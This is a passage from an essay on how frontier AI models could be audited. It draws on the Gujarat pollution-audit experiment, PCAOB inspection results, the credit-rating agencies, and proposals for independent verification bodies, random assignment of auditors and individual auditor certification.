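| Gap between auditors' and engineers' results | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

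The last row compares the shares of readings that the auditors and the engineers found to be within the legal limit. Near the end of the second year, the engineers took unannounced measurements at factories in both groups. Under the usual arrangement, auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the engineers found 56%. For airborne particles, auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. The engineers put 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit.

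The new arrangement did not bring in better auditors. The researchers invited every private audit firm that the regulator had already certified, and more volunteered than they needed. Nine firms worked under both arrangements in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two arrangements, the researchers found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one.

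About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest factories risked the most from an honest report. An accurate AI audit would probably have a similarly limited effect if nobody acted on its findings.

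The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise that change. They also warn that the effects could fade, for instance if auditors colluded with the engineers who checked them. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300.

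A harder examination would probably have done little to improve audits in Gujarat, because the auditors knew how to measure pollution and many apparently chose not to. However, the experiment did not compare examined auditors with unexamined ones, so it is evidence about the power of incentives rather than the value of tests.

Auditing a frontier model also takes more judgement than measuring pollution. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their results was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest AI evaluators could get different results because one found a better prompt.

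In *What Does Reputation Buy*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors in Gujarat performed well despite the low overall standard. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that the auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from scrutiny. A respected certificate in AI auditing could be misused in the same way.

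### Examined, licensed and still deficient

American accountants take a demanding examination and need a licence, yet their regulator regularly finds serious problems in their audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of listed companies and counts how many were signed without enough evidence for the firm's opinion. For the Big Four firms, the share was 26% of the audits inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

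The differences between firms are large. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives 2025 deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, but 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's 2024 inspections found problems in 39% of all the audits examined and in about half of those by eight mid-sized firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a higher rate for brokerage audits, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025.

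The accountants who lead these audits have all passed the same kind of examination, so the examination is unlikely to explain why one firm's rate is six times another's. Differences in clients, staffing, supervision and quality control are more likely causes. The examination may still be useful, because nobody knows how badly accountants would have done without it.

These rates are also weak evidence about ordinary audits, because the PCAOB mainly inspects audits it considers risky. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in three audits, all chosen for risk, and none of the three led to a corrected opinion. They also reviewed only part of each audit. The PCAOB therefore warns that its results are not a representative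 sample and may not be comparable between years or firms.

None of Deloitte's 24 randomly chosen audits in 2024 and 2025 had serious deficiencies. At 95% confidence, that is still consistent with a true rate of serious deficiencies of up to 12%.

Some people doubt the latest improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that, on the earlier trend, the Big Four rate would have been 14–17% in 2025, about twice the published figure. By the time the results came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The article suggests that the board or the Commission may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but says this is speculation. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, attributes the improvement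 to meaningful progress by the firms.

If the improvement is real, new examinations probably did not cause it, because most of the partners in charge had qualified years earlier. If it is not real, the figures show how an inspection scheme can become less useful when the political leaders overseeing it change.

### Does the individual auditor matter?

Several studies suggest that the quality of a financial audit depends partly on who leads it. Gul, Wu and Yang found in 2013 that audit quality in China varied with the individual auditors who signed the reports, and that education and experience at a large firm explained part of the difference. *Audit partner characteristics, career advancement and audit quality in the USA* also links partners' personal characteristics to audit quality, with different effects in large and small firms.

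Making individuals accountable may also help. The PCAOB requires firms to disclose the partner in charge of each audit. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* found that disclosure was associated with fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. Auditors were also more likely to detect serious weaknesses in a company's financial controls.

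These studies do not isolate the effect of an examination. Large firms may give their best partners easier clients, and the partners studied had generally already qualified, so there was no uncredentialed group for comparison. The studies support checking individuals as well as firms, but they do not show whether a test is better than a published record of each person's past audits.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

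Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, wants AI companies to use independent verification organisations (IVOs). Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. If a company had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incident.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Developers that choose to take part get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom argues that governments lack the technical capacity to do this work and that companies lack the incentive. It reports that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026 and that Virginia has ordered a study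 of the model.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate them. If an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies did not help, because a strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced no penalty for years. Scholl expects IVOs to compete on speed and cost in the same way and to check only the minimum the government requires.

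Testing individuals would not have solved the problem Scholl describes. The employee who objected to the rating was competent enough to see it was wrong, and the bank went elsewhere. A developer that can choose among 50 certified AI auditors can likewise look for the most lenient one.

Freedman could reply that a government can revoke an IVO's licence, which Scholl accepts is part of the plan. Revocation would be a real threat only if the government could tell that an IVO's work was poor before a disaster revealed it. The rating agencies' mistakes took years to become obvious, and an AI auditor's might too.

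One remedy is to assign auditors at random, but Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients under the new arrangement, but the more accurate ones earned up to 50% more per audit. An AI scheme could similarly give auditors a reason to improve by rewarding accuracy with higher fees or more assignments, if there were a good way to measure accuracy.

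The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee audit firms, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. As in Gujarat, developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company that feared a strict auditor might stay out.

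California's panel has also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Koivula and Tlaie would instead have an independent nonprofit run a shared fund and set criteria for assessors, including strong internal security and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, such as insurers, businesses that use AI in risky settings, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

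AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. This could discourage lenient audits, because an insurer that relied on a careless auditor would pay for the mistake. But it would pay only up to the policy's limit, so it might still take too little care over a catastrophe that would cost far more.

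### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to check the auditors' work, no matter who pays for the audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. They want it to have many board members from outside the AI and audit industries, several sources of funding, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members. These measures are meant to make it harder for AI companies, audit firms or a single government to control the nonprofit. The recent doubts about the PCAOB are a good reason to give several governments power over board appointments and removals.

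Their idea of repeat audits is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but it would work less well in a field with few audits. If the new body repeated a random fifth of all audits, someone who led 15 a year would have a 96% chance of having at least one repeated, while someone who led two would have a 36% chance. Even the most basic frontier audits are expensive, which limits how many the body could repeat.

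A repeat audit also does not show why the first auditor missed something, but examination results could help explain it. If an auditor found 80% of planted faults in an examination but reported only 20% of the faults that repeat audits found at real companies, the regulator should look for pressure from clients, poor access or a badly run firm. If the auditor did equally badly in both, more training would be a sensible start. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the regulator would need to compare results for many auditors before concluding much about any one of them.

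Accrediting firms is the most direct way to address poor quality control. An inspector can ask who reviews a test environment before a run, whether anyone can overrule the lead auditor, and what happened after the last mistake. The PCAOB checks similar things, but US law keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but clients aren't told about them.

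### The case for testing individuals anyway

Independence does little to make an audit reliable if the auditor cannot recognise a fault. The 25 people who audited research records had no client to please and could see the complete records, yet they missed most of the planted faults. Random assignment and payment from a central fund would not have made them better at finding faults. On this evidence, AI auditing resembles the earlier example of unskilled auditors more than auditing in Gujarat did, though AI auditors may lack both skill and independence.

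Poor skill among auditors also makes dishonesty harder to punish. If hardly any auditors would have found a fault, a compromised auditor can plausibly claim to have missed it. A tested minimum standard would make that excuse less convincing, because a regulator could reasonably ask why an auditor did not report a fault that most competent auditors would have found.

A personal certificate may also help an auditor resist pressure from a client or an employer. An employee pushed to soften a finding could answer that signing would put their career at risk. They could also resign and take the certificate to another firm, which they could not do with an accreditation held by their employer.

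Certification deters lenient reports only if auditors think they might lose the certificate. Suppose the certificate is worth $1 million in future earnings and a lenient report would bring the auditor $50,000. An auditor who cares only about money would sign if the chance of being caught and decertified were 1%, for an expected loss of $10,000, but would refuse if it were 20%, for an expected loss of $200,000. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to decertify dishonest auditors, but false reporting was common because hardly anyone checked their pollution readings.

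The record in financial auditing is not very encouraging. Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions* describes research that found partners who faced enforcement were less likely than more junior staff to leave their firms. The research does not cover the tougher enforcement that the PCAOB began in 2022. Even so, a certification body should not assume that an employer will get rid of an auditor with a bad record, and may have to withdraw the certificate itself.

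Penalties can also distort an auditor's judgement. If auditors can lose their certificates only for missing faults, they will flag too many sound models. They will stay quiet about faults if they lose certificates mainly after complaints from developers. A disciplinary panel would need to judge whether the auditor's conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, which takes more work than checking whether it turned out to be right.

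India now plans to test individual auditors and control who chooses them. Under rules from its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), people can become certified environmental auditors by passing a national examination or, for a limited period, by showing relevant experience. The government can revoke a certificate for misconduct, including concealing or falsifying data, and the rules call for assigning auditors to projects at random. But another clause lets auditors accept work at the request of the company behind a project, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If companies can still choose and pay their auditors for some audits, India's auditors could be better tested but still face much the same pressure as Gujarat's did.
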